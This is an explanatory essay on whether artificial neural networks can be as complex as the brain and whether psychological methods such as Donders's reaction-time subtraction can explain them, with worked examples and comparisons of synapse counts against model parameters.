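# Whether artificial neural networks can be as complex as the brain, and whether psychology can explain them

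## Brains, artificial networks and what it means to explain them

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple numerical units arranged in layers. Programmers choose the layout of the units, and training sets the strengths of the connections between them. Each adjustable number in the network, usually the strength of one connection, is called a parameter. These networks run today's chatbots, translation services and image classifiers. Because they are built by people and from simple parts, many assume they must be simpler than brains.

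The owner of a neural network can read every parameter and every intermediate value it computes, but still cannot say from those numbers why it labelled a photograph "cat" rather than "dog". *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) notes that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to follow such code in ordinary courses. After training, however, the same network has millions of connection strengths, and Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt able to grasp how it worked.

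### How an artificial network computes

A unit multiplies each input by a weight, the strength of that input's connection, and adds up the results. It then passes the sum through a nonlinear function, a rule whose output does not change in proportion to its input. One common rule turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged.

Suppose a unit has three inputs, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, and the weights on them are 0.8, −1.5 and 0.4. The sum is

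(0.9 × 0.8) + (0.2 × −1.5) + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.72 − 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.62.

The sum is positive, so the unit's output is 0.62. If the second input rises from 0.2 to 0.8, its negative weight lowers the sum to −0.28 and the output is zero. Most real units also add a constant to the sum, which training adjusts like any weight. Without the nonlinear step, many layers could do no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

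*Philosophy of Cognitive Science In the Age of Deep Learning* (Millière, 2024) describes a network as an input layer that receives the data, an output layer that produces the response, and one or more hidden layers between them. In an image classifier, the inputs might be the brightness values of the pixels and the outputs a score for each possible label. Each hidden unit does the small sum above on the numbers it receives from the units before it.

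Training usually starts from random weights. The training program feeds in an example with a known answer, measures the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. If the right output in the example above was 1, the unit fell short by 0.38. A simple rule changes each weight by the product of a small step size, the error and the input on that connection. With a step size of 0.2, the weights become about 0.868, −1.485 and 0.438, and the output for the same inputs rises from 0.62 to 0.70. The first weight changes most because it had the largest input.

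Nobody specifies the right output for a unit in a hidden layer. Backpropagation, an algorithm researchers took up in the 1980s, instead works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how much each earlier weight contributed to it. The training program repeats the procedure over many examples. Each correction is as simple as the one above, but nobody chooses the final weights or needs to know what any of them is for.

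### Neurons and synapses

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells, mostly on branching fibres called dendrites. Each signal slightly raises or lowers the voltage across the neuron's membrane. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse along its output fibre, the axon. A synapse is the junction where the axon meets another cell. At most synapses, the pulse releases a chemical that crosses a narrow gap and raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving cell. Synapses differ in how strongly they affect the receiving cell, and their strength changes with activity. Neuroscientists call this change plasticity and regard it as a main basis of learning.

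The artificial unit was deliberately modelled on the neuron. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a simplified mathematical model of the neuron in 1943 and, as Millière recounts, proved that networks of such units can in principle compute any logical function. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt showed that the perceptron, a network with trainable weights, could learn to classify patterns. In the usual comparison, a weight stands for the strength of a synapse, the sum for the voltage, and the nonlinear function for the firing threshold. The model leaves out the chemistry of the cell and the timing of its pulses.

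### Three senses of complexity

Whether a network is as complex as a brain depends on what counts as complexity. *How can we think the complex?* lists several things that make a system more complex, including the number of distinct components and the number of connections, and concludes that no universal measure exists. *Complex systems* (2016) sorts the many competing measures by whether they capture how hard a system is to describe, how hard it is to create, or how organised it is. Three senses of complexity matter most for comparing brains with networks.

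*Size* is the number of parts and connections. It is the easiest to count, and comparisons between parameters and synapses use it.

*Description length* is the length of the shortest complete description of a system. A million sevens in a row have a very short description ("write 7 a million times"), while the shortest description of a million random digits is the digits themselves. Kolmogorov complexity defines this exactly for a string as the size of the shortest program that makes a standard computer print the string and stop. No general procedure can find that program, so the size of a compressed network or brain model is only an upper bound on its description length.

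*Organisation* is the variety of a system's parts and the way they are arranged and interact. Random digits have the greatest possible description length but no organisation. To measure organisation, Gell-Mann and Lloyd proposed "effective complexity", the length of a highly compressed description of a system's regularities, leaving out anything random or incidental. Weaver, in *Science and complexity*, had earlier made a related distinction between "disorganized complexity", where the variables are so numerous that probability theory can handle them in bulk, and organised complexity, which lies between disorganized complexity and simple problems with few variables.

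Size, organisation and description length can rank the complexity of the same two things differently. A heap of sand has millions of grains and a bicycle perhaps a thousand parts, so by size the heap is far more complex. By organisation the bicycle is more complex, because its chain, gears and brakes differ from one another and work only in the right arrangement. Which of the two needs the longer description depends on how much detail is required. If the description must give the position of every grain, the heap needs the longer one. If the grains are interchangeable, a sentence is enough for the heap, but the bicycle still needs drawings. Standish also uses the sand pile in *Concept and Definition of Complexity*, and concludes that two observers can agree on how complex a system is only if they first agree on which differences count.

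The same choice comes up with artificial networks. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the file but not the network's behaviour. A network's description length can also change while its number of parameters stays the same. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "grokking", in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples and then, fairly suddenly, begins to handle new ones well. Estimates of its description length typically fall at that point, as if the network had replaced a long list of cases with a shorter rule.

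Two systems can be equally complex in any of these senses without working alike or having the same abilities. A piano and a motorcycle may need equally thick books of drawings, though they work differently. A pocket calculator is far simpler than a brain but is better at long division than almost everyone.

### The black-box problem

Engineers and psychologists both call a system a black box when they cannot explain why it behaves as it does, even if they know its inputs, its outputs and sometimes all its parts. Taylor and Taylor (2020) write in *Artificial cognition* that a reader with 50 years left to live could not finish reading the parameters of some image classifiers in practical use. At one number a second, without sleep, a person could read about 1.6 billion numbers in 50 years. Reading the parameters of a system with 100 billion of them would take more than 3,000 years.

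Faster reading would not solve the problem, though. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) argues that even when a researcher knows every connection in an artificial network, the activity of every unit, the training rule and the full history of training, it is still unclear what it would mean to understand the network. Researchers have also mapped all the neurons and connections of the worm *C. elegans*, but He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note that the map alone was not enough to describe how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour. Artificial networks are much easier to experiment on than brains, since a researcher can copy one, rerun its training or change any number in it. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that does this, has collected many results, but *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*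 still calls it "pre-paradigmatic", with little agreement on an overall framework.

All these cases lack an explanation, meaning a causal account of a behaviour that people can follow and that predicts what happens under new conditions. Taylor and Taylor give the example of a bank whose AI system has refused a loan. If the bank can say only that the applicant scored low on certain variables, and cannot be sure these were the reason, it has reported a correlation. A causal account would have to survive experiments designed to prove it wrong.

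Researchers often cannot look inside a system at all, because the company that owns it keeps its workings secret. Psychologists have worked under much the same restriction since the nineteenth century. Taylor and Taylor conclude that psychologists' methods should carry over, and they use the name "artificial cognition" for a field that would run psychological experiments on machines.

### Inferring a stage that nobody can see

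The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders gave the classic demonstration of how such methods work. Many scientists of his time believed that thought was instantaneous. In 1850 Hermann von Helmholtz had shown that nerve signals, at least, are fairly slow. According to *Measuring the Speed of Mental Processing* (2004), Helmholtz stimulated a frog's nerve and timed the impulse's arrival at one point and then at another farther along. Subtracting one time from the other cancelled any delays common to both measurements and gave a speed of about 30 metres per second.

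Donders applied the same subtraction to mental steps in work he first reported in 1865 and published in 1868. The Donders Institute's *Biography F.C. Donders* describes three tasks. He assumed that each task adds one stage to the one before it. The reaction times below are invented.

| Task | Assumed stages | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: press a button when a light comes on | perceive, respond | 200 ms |
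| Go/no-go: press for a green light, do nothing for a red one | perceive, tell the colours apart, respond | 290 ms |
| Choice: press left for green, right for red | perceive, tell the colours apart, choose a hand, respond | 350 ms |

The go/no-go task takes 90 milliseconds longer than the simple one, so telling the colours apart takes 90 milliseconds. The choice task takes 60 milliseconds longer than the go/no-go task, which is the time needed to choose a hand. The experimenter controlled the lights and timed the button presses, then inferred how long each stage takes without observing either.

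Donders's real figures were of about this size. According to an early account of the experiments in *Physiology and Pathology of the Brain and Nervous System*, people took 154 milliseconds longer when they had to signal with the right hand for red light and the left for white. When they had to repeat a spoken vowel, they took 56 milliseconds longer if they didn't know which of two vowels they would hear, and 86 milliseconds longer if there were five possible vowels.

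The arithmetic assumes that the stages run one after another and that adding a stage leaves the others unchanged, and this assumption can fail. *Measuring the Speed of Mental Processing* reports that some later studies found choice tasks faster on average than go/no-go tasks, which would give the choosing stage a negative duration. It attributes this to practice, because people become expert at whatever task they repeat, and an expert's times are not comparable with a novice's. Psychologists responded by keeping the task the same and varying only the amount of work in it. If finding the letter N takes 600 milliseconds among 4 letters and 1,080 among 16 (again invented figures), the 12 extra letters add 480 milliseconds, or 40 each. Donders's version of the idea did not last, but according to *Trial-by-trial detection of cognitive events in neural time-series*, the main theories in the field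 still hold that a reaction time is made up of the times of several hidden processes.

A finding of this kind describes the procedure a mind follows, but not which neurons carry it out. The neuroscientist David Marr separated three levels of studying such a system: what it computes, by what procedure, and in what hardware. He and colleagues illustrate them with a supermarket cash register. The register computes sums. Its procedure might be to add the rightmost digits first and carry to the left, and its hardware might be cogs or silicon. Knowing the answer at one level is not enough to work out the others, since cogs and silicon can follow the same procedure and different procedures can give the same sum.

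In *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, Budding and Zednik (2024) find a similar division in research on AI systems. Some methods start from behaviour, as psychology does, and can predict what a system will do without showing that it works internally as the model describes. Others start from the internal parts, as neuroscience does, and can show what a part responds to without predicting what the whole system will do.

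Donders could measure how long people took to choose which hand to respond with, without knowing how many neurons a brain has or how they are connected. Is there any reason to assume that artificial networks are simpler than brains in size, description length or organisation? And does the answer determine whether the methods of psychology can explain these networks? The two questions may have little to do with each other.

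## Arguments for and against assuming that artificial networks are simpler than brains

Researchers often treat artificial networks as simpler than brains without giving a reason. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience*, for example, refers in passing to "much more complex biological neural networks". Those who do give a reason usually say that people built the networks, that the networks' units are simple, or that the networks can do less than a person.

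### "People built it, so it is simple"

A clock's designer knows what every wheel is for, but the programmers of a neural network design only its layout and training procedure. Lillicrap and Kording build on this difference, arguing that researchers can vary the short training code and apply it to new problems but have no comparably short account of the trained network. If they had one, programmers could write a good image classifier directly, without training.

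Lillicrap and Kording explain the gap by asking how far a few rules can replace a long list of cases. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player needs only three rules to be unbeatable. No such short list of rules is known for Go. Even if a game lasts 800 moves with only 100 reasonable options at each, there are 10¹⁶⁰⁰ possible games. Writers of instructional books have long tried to reduce strong play to a set of rules, largely without success, because any small set leaves out rules that still make a large difference.

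Object recognition is hard to compress for a similar reason. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. These facts don't follow from a general principle, so a system has to store them. People can recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object and know a lot about each. Most of the information in a trained network therefore comes from the world, and its programmers never had to understand it.

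Brains also change their connections as they learn, and Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that the brain's rules of development and learning may likewise be far easier to understand than the connections that result. They advise neuroscientists to study how the brain learns to work before studying how it works. Many neuroscientists hope instead for a description at a middle level, much as physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking its atoms. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this will succeed for complicated tasks, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each neuron may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life.

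The conjecture rests on an analogy, and Lillicrap and Kording admit that brains may be modular, noisy or nearly linear in ways that make them easier to understand than artificial networks. Trained networks may also have short descriptions that no one has found; the fall in description length during grokking is weak evidence for this.

### Code, weights, genes and synapses in numbers

A rough calculation shows how much shorter the instructions for producing a network or a brain can be than a description of the result. Suppose the training code has 100 lines of 50 characters, at 8 bits per character, and the network has 50 million weights of 32 bits each. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers cannot readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. They also estimate that human DNA contains at most 6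 billion bits of information. KeAi's *Convergence of Brain-Inspired AI and AGI* (2023) gives the brain 86 billion neurons with up to 10,000 synapses each, and the table counts only one bit per synapse.

| | Role | Approximate bits |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | recipe | 40 thousand |
| Trained weights | result | 1.6 billion |
| Weights after compression | result | 3.2 million |
| Human genome | recipe | 6 billion, at most |
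| Synapses of a human brain | result | 860 trillion |

The weights take up 40,000 times as many bits as the code, and 80 times as many even after compression. The synapses take up about 140,000 times as many bits as the genome. A network isn't shown to be simple by having code that fits on two pages, because that compares the instructions for building the network with a finished brain. The brain would also count as simple if it were judged by its genome, which fits on a memory stick.

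Comparing the genome with the 100 lines of code for an artificial network suggests that the brain is more complex, but by an uncertain margin. Much of the genome is repetitive or does not code for proteins, and most of its 20,000 or so genes probably have nothing specific to do with brains. The code also relies on large libraries, which a strict count would include.

A strict count might also have to include the training data. The code, the photographs and the random starting weights together describe the trained network completely, since anyone who had them could in principle repeat the training and get the same network. But a million photographs of 100 kilobytes each come to 800 billion bits, 500 times as many as the weights, so it would be shorter to list the weights. The 100 lines of code are a short description of the trained network only for someone who already has the photographs.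 Mathematicians call this a conditional description length, the length of the shortest program that produces one thing when given another as input.

It is defensible either to count the training photographs or to leave them out, as long as the same rule applies to everything a person has seen and heard. Leaving out both makes the comparison one between code and genome. If both count, the comparison depends on how much of a lifetime's experience a brain retains, which nobody knows.

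Some networks learn without outside data. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself. In principle, its code, the rules of the game and the random starting numbers determine every final weight. The weights therefore have a very short description, although nobody can read the program's strategy from the code. The mathematical definition of description length ignores how long a program takes to run. Lillicrap and Kording have a stricter standard, a description that people can follow and use. By that standard, a network can be too complicated to understand even when its description length is small.

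### "Its units are simple, so the whole is simple"

A unit that multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results to a constant and replaces negative sums with 0 can do very little alone. For instance, it cannot detect whether exactly one of two switches is on. Let each switch be 0 or 1, and suppose the output should be 1 when exactly one switch is on and 0 otherwise. With both switches off, the sum is the constant, which must be 0 or less for the output to be 0. Each switch alone must bring the sum up to 1, so each weight must be at least 1. Turning on the second switch then adds its weight to a sum that is already 1, so the total is at least 2 and the output cannot be 0.

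Two such units and an output unit solve the problem. The first unit adds the values of the two switches. The second adds them, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero. The output unit subtracts twice the second unit's result from the first unit's result.

| Switches | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| both off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one on | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both on | 2 | 1 | 0 |

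No unit in this network can detect "exactly one" by itself; the ability comes from the connections. Adding units also quickly increases the number of possible combinations. Each hidden unit is either at zero (off) or above it (on), so 20 units have up to 1,048,576 on-off combinations, and the network applies a different formula to its inputs for each one. With 300 units, the limit is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Not every combination occurs in practice, and a network with many of them may still follow a regular pattern. But simple units place no useful limit on the complexity of the whole. If they did, brains would also be simple, since they consist of molecules that obey a few physical laws.

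A better argument about the parts is that those of the brain are more varied. Brains contain many types of cell. Their neurons communicate through a range of chemicals, some of which spread well beyond a single synapse, and evolution has shaped their large-scale layout over hundreds of millions of years. A typical artificial network repeats one or two kinds of unit in similar layers. These differences are a strong reason to think that the brain's organisation is more complex.

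The strength of the argument that artificial networks are simpler than brains depends on which biological differences matter for processing information. A neuron also has to feed itself, repair itself and remove waste, and some of its chemistry serves only those purposes. Artificial units start out alike but become different through training, so a trained network has more variety than its initial design. A network can also make up for having simpler units by having more of them. Live Science's *Novel Chinese computing architecture 'inspired by human brain' can lead to AGI* reports on a study in which a small network of detailed model neurons did as well as a much larger conventional network. Which of the two was more complex depends on whether complexity is measured by the size of the network or by the detail of its units.

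Other authors use the architecture of neural networks to argue about their abilities. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, draws on neuroscience, philosophy and learning theory to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system with the range of a human mind, cannot emerge from current neural networks at any scale. Liu and Ye also argue from architecture in *Artificial neural network and the prospect of AGI* (2025). But a system can be complex without having general intelligence, as a weather system is, so a network could still be as complex as a brain even if its architecture rules out general intelligence.

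### "It does less than a person, so it is simpler"

AI systems now do less than people on some tasks but not on others. By late 2026 they had proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for more than a century, and they often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In open-ended research, they still tended to settle for their first attempt and overlook the most important findings.

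Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that any likeness between AI systems and human cognition is bound to be superficial. They present a mathematical proof that creating a system with human-like cognition is intractable, meaning it is possible in principle but the resources needed grow disproportionately as situations become more complex. They conclude that any AI system made in the next few decades will be a "decoy", astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind or even one of its coherent capacities.

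Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes of situations paired with human behaviour, with no errors or bias in the data, and can use any learning method, present or future. She also has a guarantee that a suitable program exists. Her task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program *A*, no longer than a given limit, such that

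Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

Here *s* is a situation that takes *n* binary digits to describe, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours a human might show in that situation. The fraction is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is human-like. The last term, ε(*n*), is a small margin that may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

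The program has to do only slightly better than chance. If 4 of 1,024 possible behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds 0.39 per cent of the time. With *n* = 100 and a margin of 1/*n*², the program has to succeed about 0.40 per cent of the time. Dr. Ingenia's method need not find such a program on every attempt, as long as its chance of finding one is not negligible.

The proof is by contradiction and uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver is given inputs, each paired with a 0 or a 1, and must decide whether some efficient program below a certain length predicts the digit perfectly or no program below that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara had already proved that deciding between them is intractable. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could give it the puzzle's examples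 as if they were situations and behaviours, then test the resulting program on fresh examples. If a program beat chance after enough repetitions, the solver could conclude that a perfect one exists, while repeated failure would indicate the other answer. Since the puzzle is intractable, no such learning method can exist.

### The replies to the proof

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof does not depend on the behaviour being human. With "the correct labels for ImageNet photographs" in place of "human behaviour", the same steps would prove that no network can tractably learn to label the photographs, which networks have been doing since 2012. The steps would also rule out learning the trivial task of sorting pictures into those darker and those brighter than a mid-grey.

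Guerzhoy traces the error to a change in where the examples come from. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, the examples come from human behaviour. In the proof, they may come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including sources deliberately built to be unpredictable. A learning method might succeed on human behaviour but fail on those sources. The proof therefore shows that some sources are intractable to learn from, which computer scientists had known since the 1980s, but not that human behaviour is one of them. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, chess players' moves follow the rules of chess.

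Problems that are intractable in general often have easy cases. Guerzhoy's example is deciding whether a logical formula can be true, which is easy if each clause has only two terms. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* makes a similar point about biology. Predicting how an arbitrary chain of amino acids will fold may be intractable, but evolution has kept mostly chains that fold reliably, and DeepMind's program AlphaFold learned to predict those.

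A learning method also has inductive biases, which are built-in preferences for some patterns over others. No method is better than another when averaged over all imaginable problems, but a method can do very well on a particular problem that suits its biases. Image networks, for example, learned quickly partly because their layout suits natural images. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and then show that no possible bias suits it.

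One possible repair to the argument is to point out that people can carry out algorithms, including some whose results nobody can predict from examples. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and usually need pen and paper for such algorithms. Including the written steps in the data may make learning much easier, while leaving them out may make the task impossible for an uninteresting reason, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key.

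Guerzhoy claims only that the proof leaves open whether human-like AI is achievable, and on that point the objection succeeds. Van Rooij and colleagues defend their result as a lower bound, arguing that real engineers face worse conditions than Dr. Ingenia. But although they give her perfect data, they also make her task harder by requiring her method to work on sources that have nothing to do with people.

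They also conclude that existing systems fail to meet even the low bar in the formula, which does not follow from the theorem. The theorem concerns how quickly the difficulty of learning grows with *n*, not how well a particular system does at a particular *n*. And a chatbot's reply to an ordinary question is far more likely than a random string of letters to be something a person might have written.

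Guerzhoy's later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), raises a further difficulty for arguments of this kind, which rely on unproved assumptions, notably that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are not easy to solve). A physical process on Earth has already produced organisms with human language. If producing them is intractable, either the assumption is false or something exponentially unlikely happened. This is a problem for the broad claim that creating human-like cognition is intractable, but less so for the claim that learning it from examples of behaviour is intractable, since evolution had no human behaviour to copy.

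Van Rooij and Guest restated the result in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* in 2026 without answering Guerzhoy's objection. They write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. They accept that AI systems may mimic or predict people on well-defined tasks, and deny only that this extends to human cognition in general. Success at mathematics or programming therefore doesn't directly refute their claim, but without the proof, their forecast needs other evidence.

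### Why ability does not measure complexity

Even a sound proof of this kind would not show that networks are simpler than brains. Dr. Ingenia's difficulty is finding the right program, and van Rooij and colleagues assume that one exists within her length limit. Something simple can still be hard to find. For example, a 12-digit lock combination is short, but guessing it may take a trillion tries.

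Ability and complexity can also vary independently in existing networks. If researchers can compress an image classifier from 50 million weights to 100,000 with little loss of accuracy, then two networks of nearly equal ability differ 500-fold in size. Randomly shuffling a trained network's weights leaves it unable to recognise anything, but it still has the same number of parts, and its description may well be longer because the shuffling has destroyed its regularities. A newborn baby cannot play chess, but nobody infers from this that its brain is simpler than a chess program.

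*In Our Own Image* (2024) summarises Landgrebe and Smith's argument that no digital system will reach human-level intelligence, because digital systems can only carry out what mathematics can simulate and the human mind is too complex to simulate in this way. The argument requires that a machine simulate a mind in order to match it, but a calculator matches people at arithmetic without simulating how they do it.

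A model can handle a system more complex than itself by treating the parts it cannot predict as chance. A weather forecaster, for example, can give a 30 per cent chance of rain without following every air current. *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) gives a mathematical account of machine learning along these lines, in which models use probability to handle data from sources that may be harder to compute than the models themselves. A network's success at predicting what people will say therefore does not show whether it is much simpler than they are.

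### The burden of proof

Rejecting these reasons for thinking that artificial networks are simpler than brains does not show that they are equally complex. That claim needs its own evidence. Without evidence about how the two compare, there are no grounds for assuming either that networks are simpler or that they are as complex as brains.

The evidence needed to compare artificial networks with brains depends on what "complexity" means. If it means size, people can compare the two by counting, once they agree what to count. If it means the length of the shortest possible description, the comparison is much harder, because a system compressed to 5 million bits may still have a shorter description, not yet found, than one compressed to 3 million. If it means organisation, the brain's variety of cells and chemical signals is evidence that the brain is more complex, though nobody has shown how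 much of that variety matters for cognition.

Lillicrap and Kording have no doubt that an image network would be far easier to understand than a human brain, because researchers have full access to the network. But a system can be easier to study without being simpler.

Artificial networks and brains both vary too much in complexity to be ranked as two classes. A three-unit network that detects a single switch is simpler than any brain by every measure, but a large language model has far more connections than the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. Anyone comparing the two has to specify which network, which brain and which sense of complexity they mean.

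## Measured comparisons of brains and artificial networks

Researchers can count the parameters of a released artificial network exactly, but their counts of the human brain's neurons and synapses are surprisingly rough.

### Counting neurons, synapses and parameters

Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traces the usual figure of 86 billion neurons to a 2009 study of four men's brains, which found a mean of 86.1 billion and a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. For a sample of four, the 95 per cent margin of error is 3.18 × 8.1 / √4, or about 13 billion, so the true average for men could be from 73 to 99 billion. Goriely found only one other study of the whole brain, which used the same method on five elderly women and implies an average between 61 and 73 billion. Differences in sex, age and brain weight don't clearly account for the gap.

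The number of synapses is even less certain. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, collects estimates ranging from 1,000 to 30,000 per neuron, and cites a standard textbook that gives 100 trillion for the whole brain. Nowinski multiplies the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron and halves the result, because each synapse joins two neurons and would otherwise count twice. Halving is correct only if the figure per neuron includes both incoming and outgoing synapses.

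Kimi K3, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is one of the largest artificial networks of known size. Moonshot released all the model's weights in July 2026, and *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. The largest Chinese models before it had 1.6 trillion, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. The developers of the leading American systems keep their weights private, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* notes, and do not disclose how many there are, so some of those systems may be larger.

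Dividing the brain's synapses by Kimi K3's parameters gives very different ratios, depending on the estimate.

| Estimate | Calculation | Synapses | Ratio to Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 61 billion × 1,000, halved | 30.5 trillion | 11 |
| Textbook | – | 100 trillion | 36 |
| Middle | 86 billion × 10,000, halved | 430 trillion | 154 |
| Highest | 99 billion × 30,000, not halved | 2,970 trillion | 1,061 |

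The highest estimate is almost certainly too high because it applies a figure from the cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, to every neuron. Most neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, where the most common type of cell has only a few inputs.

In 2024, a common estimate was that the brain had at least 100 times as many synapses as the largest transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, had parameters. For Kimi K3, that is true only if the brain has more than 280 trillion synapses. Using the textbook synapse count, the gap has shrunk to a factor of about 30.

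### Why a parameter is not a synapse

These ratios treat one parameter as equivalent to one synapse, but a parameter normally stays fixed after training, while the strength of a synapse can change within a fraction of a second as signals pass through it.

Artificial networks can use the same parameter in many places. Many image classifiers slide a small filter across the picture to look for an edge or a patch of colour. A filter of three by three pixels has nine weights. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the network applies it at about 50,000 positions, so these nine parameters produce about 450,000 connections. A brain cannot copy a synapse, so it needs separate synapses for each part of the visual field. Counting connections instead of parameters would make such a network look far larger.

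Kimi K3 looks smaller if we count only the parameters it uses for each token (a word or piece of a word). According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, that is 104 billion, less than 4 per cent of the total. The textbook estimate for the brain is about 960 synapses for each of these parameters. But a brain doesn't use all its synapses at every moment either, and no comparable figure exists for how many it uses.

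Synapses carry information through which neurons they connect, as well as how strongly, because only a small fraction of the possible connections exist. There are about 7 × 10²¹ possible connections from one neuron to another among 86 billion neurons, and 100 trillion synapses can fill at most one in 74 million of them. Nowinski allows 14 bytes per synapse just to identify the two cells and the points where they meet. A weight in an artificial network usually takes up four bytes or fewer and needs no extra bytes to identify the units it joins, because the programmers' layout already determines them.

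### Imitating one neuron with a network

Neurons are more elaborate than artificial units, so another approach is to ask how large an artificial network has to be to do the work of a single neuron. *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020) applies this approach to a computer simulation of a rat's layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large neuron with widely branching dendrites that carries much of the cortex's output. The simulation divides the cell into many small compartments, each with up to 12 kinds of ion channel (pores that let charged particles through the membrane), and solves thousands of equations to track the voltage.

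They first tested the method on a much simpler simulated neuron, which adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away over time, and fires when that total reaches a threshold. An artificial network with a single hidden unit reproduced this neuron's output almost perfectly.

They then sent the detailed cell random patterns of input pulses, equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses firing once a second and 2,000 inhibitory ones firing four times a second. Each artificial network received the recent pulses and predicted, for every millisecond, the cell's voltage and whether it would fire. The researchers trained the networks with backpropagation and tested them on patterns not used in training.

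Ordinary fully connected networks, even deep and wide ones, failed. A temporal convolutional network, which slides its filters along time, succeeded with seven layers of 128 units each. It accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in voltage. Given one millisecond in which the cell fired and another in which it did not, it assigned a higher probability of firing to the first 99.1 per cent of the time. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the required depth as five to eight layers.

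That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the cell fired only about once a second. At the threshold the researchers chose, the network wrongly predicted a pulse in 0.2 per cent of the silent milliseconds, or about two false alarms for every real pulse. Some of these may have been real pulses predicted a millisecond early or late.

Most of the depth came from one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor. It is a channel at a synapse that responds to the chemical signal glutamate but passes much more current if the membrane's voltage is already raised. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on whether its neighbours have just been active, and the current lasts for tens of milliseconds. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation and increased the input to keep the cell firing at the same rate, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units predicted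 its output equally well, though a single hidden unit was still not enough.

### What the result does and does not say about neurons

*In the Spotlight*, from ELSC, the Jerusalem brain research centre where the experiment took place, says that simulating one cortical neuron takes 600 to 900 artificial units. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* says that a modern network needs five to eight layers to match the complexity of a single neuron. Both statements are true only of the networks that Beniaguev and colleagues tried. They call the size of their network an upper bound and say that a network with a different architecture might be much smaller.

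*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with internal memory values that fade at different speeds, much as the voltage and chemical concentrations in a real cell do. Trained on the same simulated data, the model reached the same accuracy with far fewer parameters.

| Model | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | about 10 million |
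| LSTM (an older type of network with memory) | 266,000 |
| Expressive Leaky Memory neuron | 53,000 |
| The same, with inputs grouped into branches | 8,000 |

The convolutional network has no memory, so it must recompute the cell's present state from recent inputs at every step, which accounts for much of its size. But the smaller models are still more complex than a weighted sum. Spieler and colleagues needed 10 to 20 memory values for good predictions, and accuracy dropped considerably when they simplified how the inputs combine.

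The parameter estimate for the whole cortex depends heavily on which neuron model is used. At 10 million parameters per neuron, the cortex's roughly 15 billion neurons would need 150 quadrillion, about 54,000 times as many as Kimi K3 has. At 8,000 per neuron, they would need 120 trillion, or 43 times as many. Even the smaller total may be too high. Beniaguev and colleagues suggest that learning changes only the input weights of a neuron's equivalent network, while the deeper layers stay fixed. If all cells of one type share those deeper layers, a description of the brain needs to include them only once per type.

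The experiment also leaves out a lot of biology. The cell was a simulation, its inputs were random, and its synapses did not learn. And the experiment tested only how artificial units can imitate a neuron, not the reverse. A real neuron either fires or doesn't, so reproducing an artificial unit's output to seven decimal places would presumably take many neurons, but nobody concludes from this that the artificial unit is more complex than a neuron.

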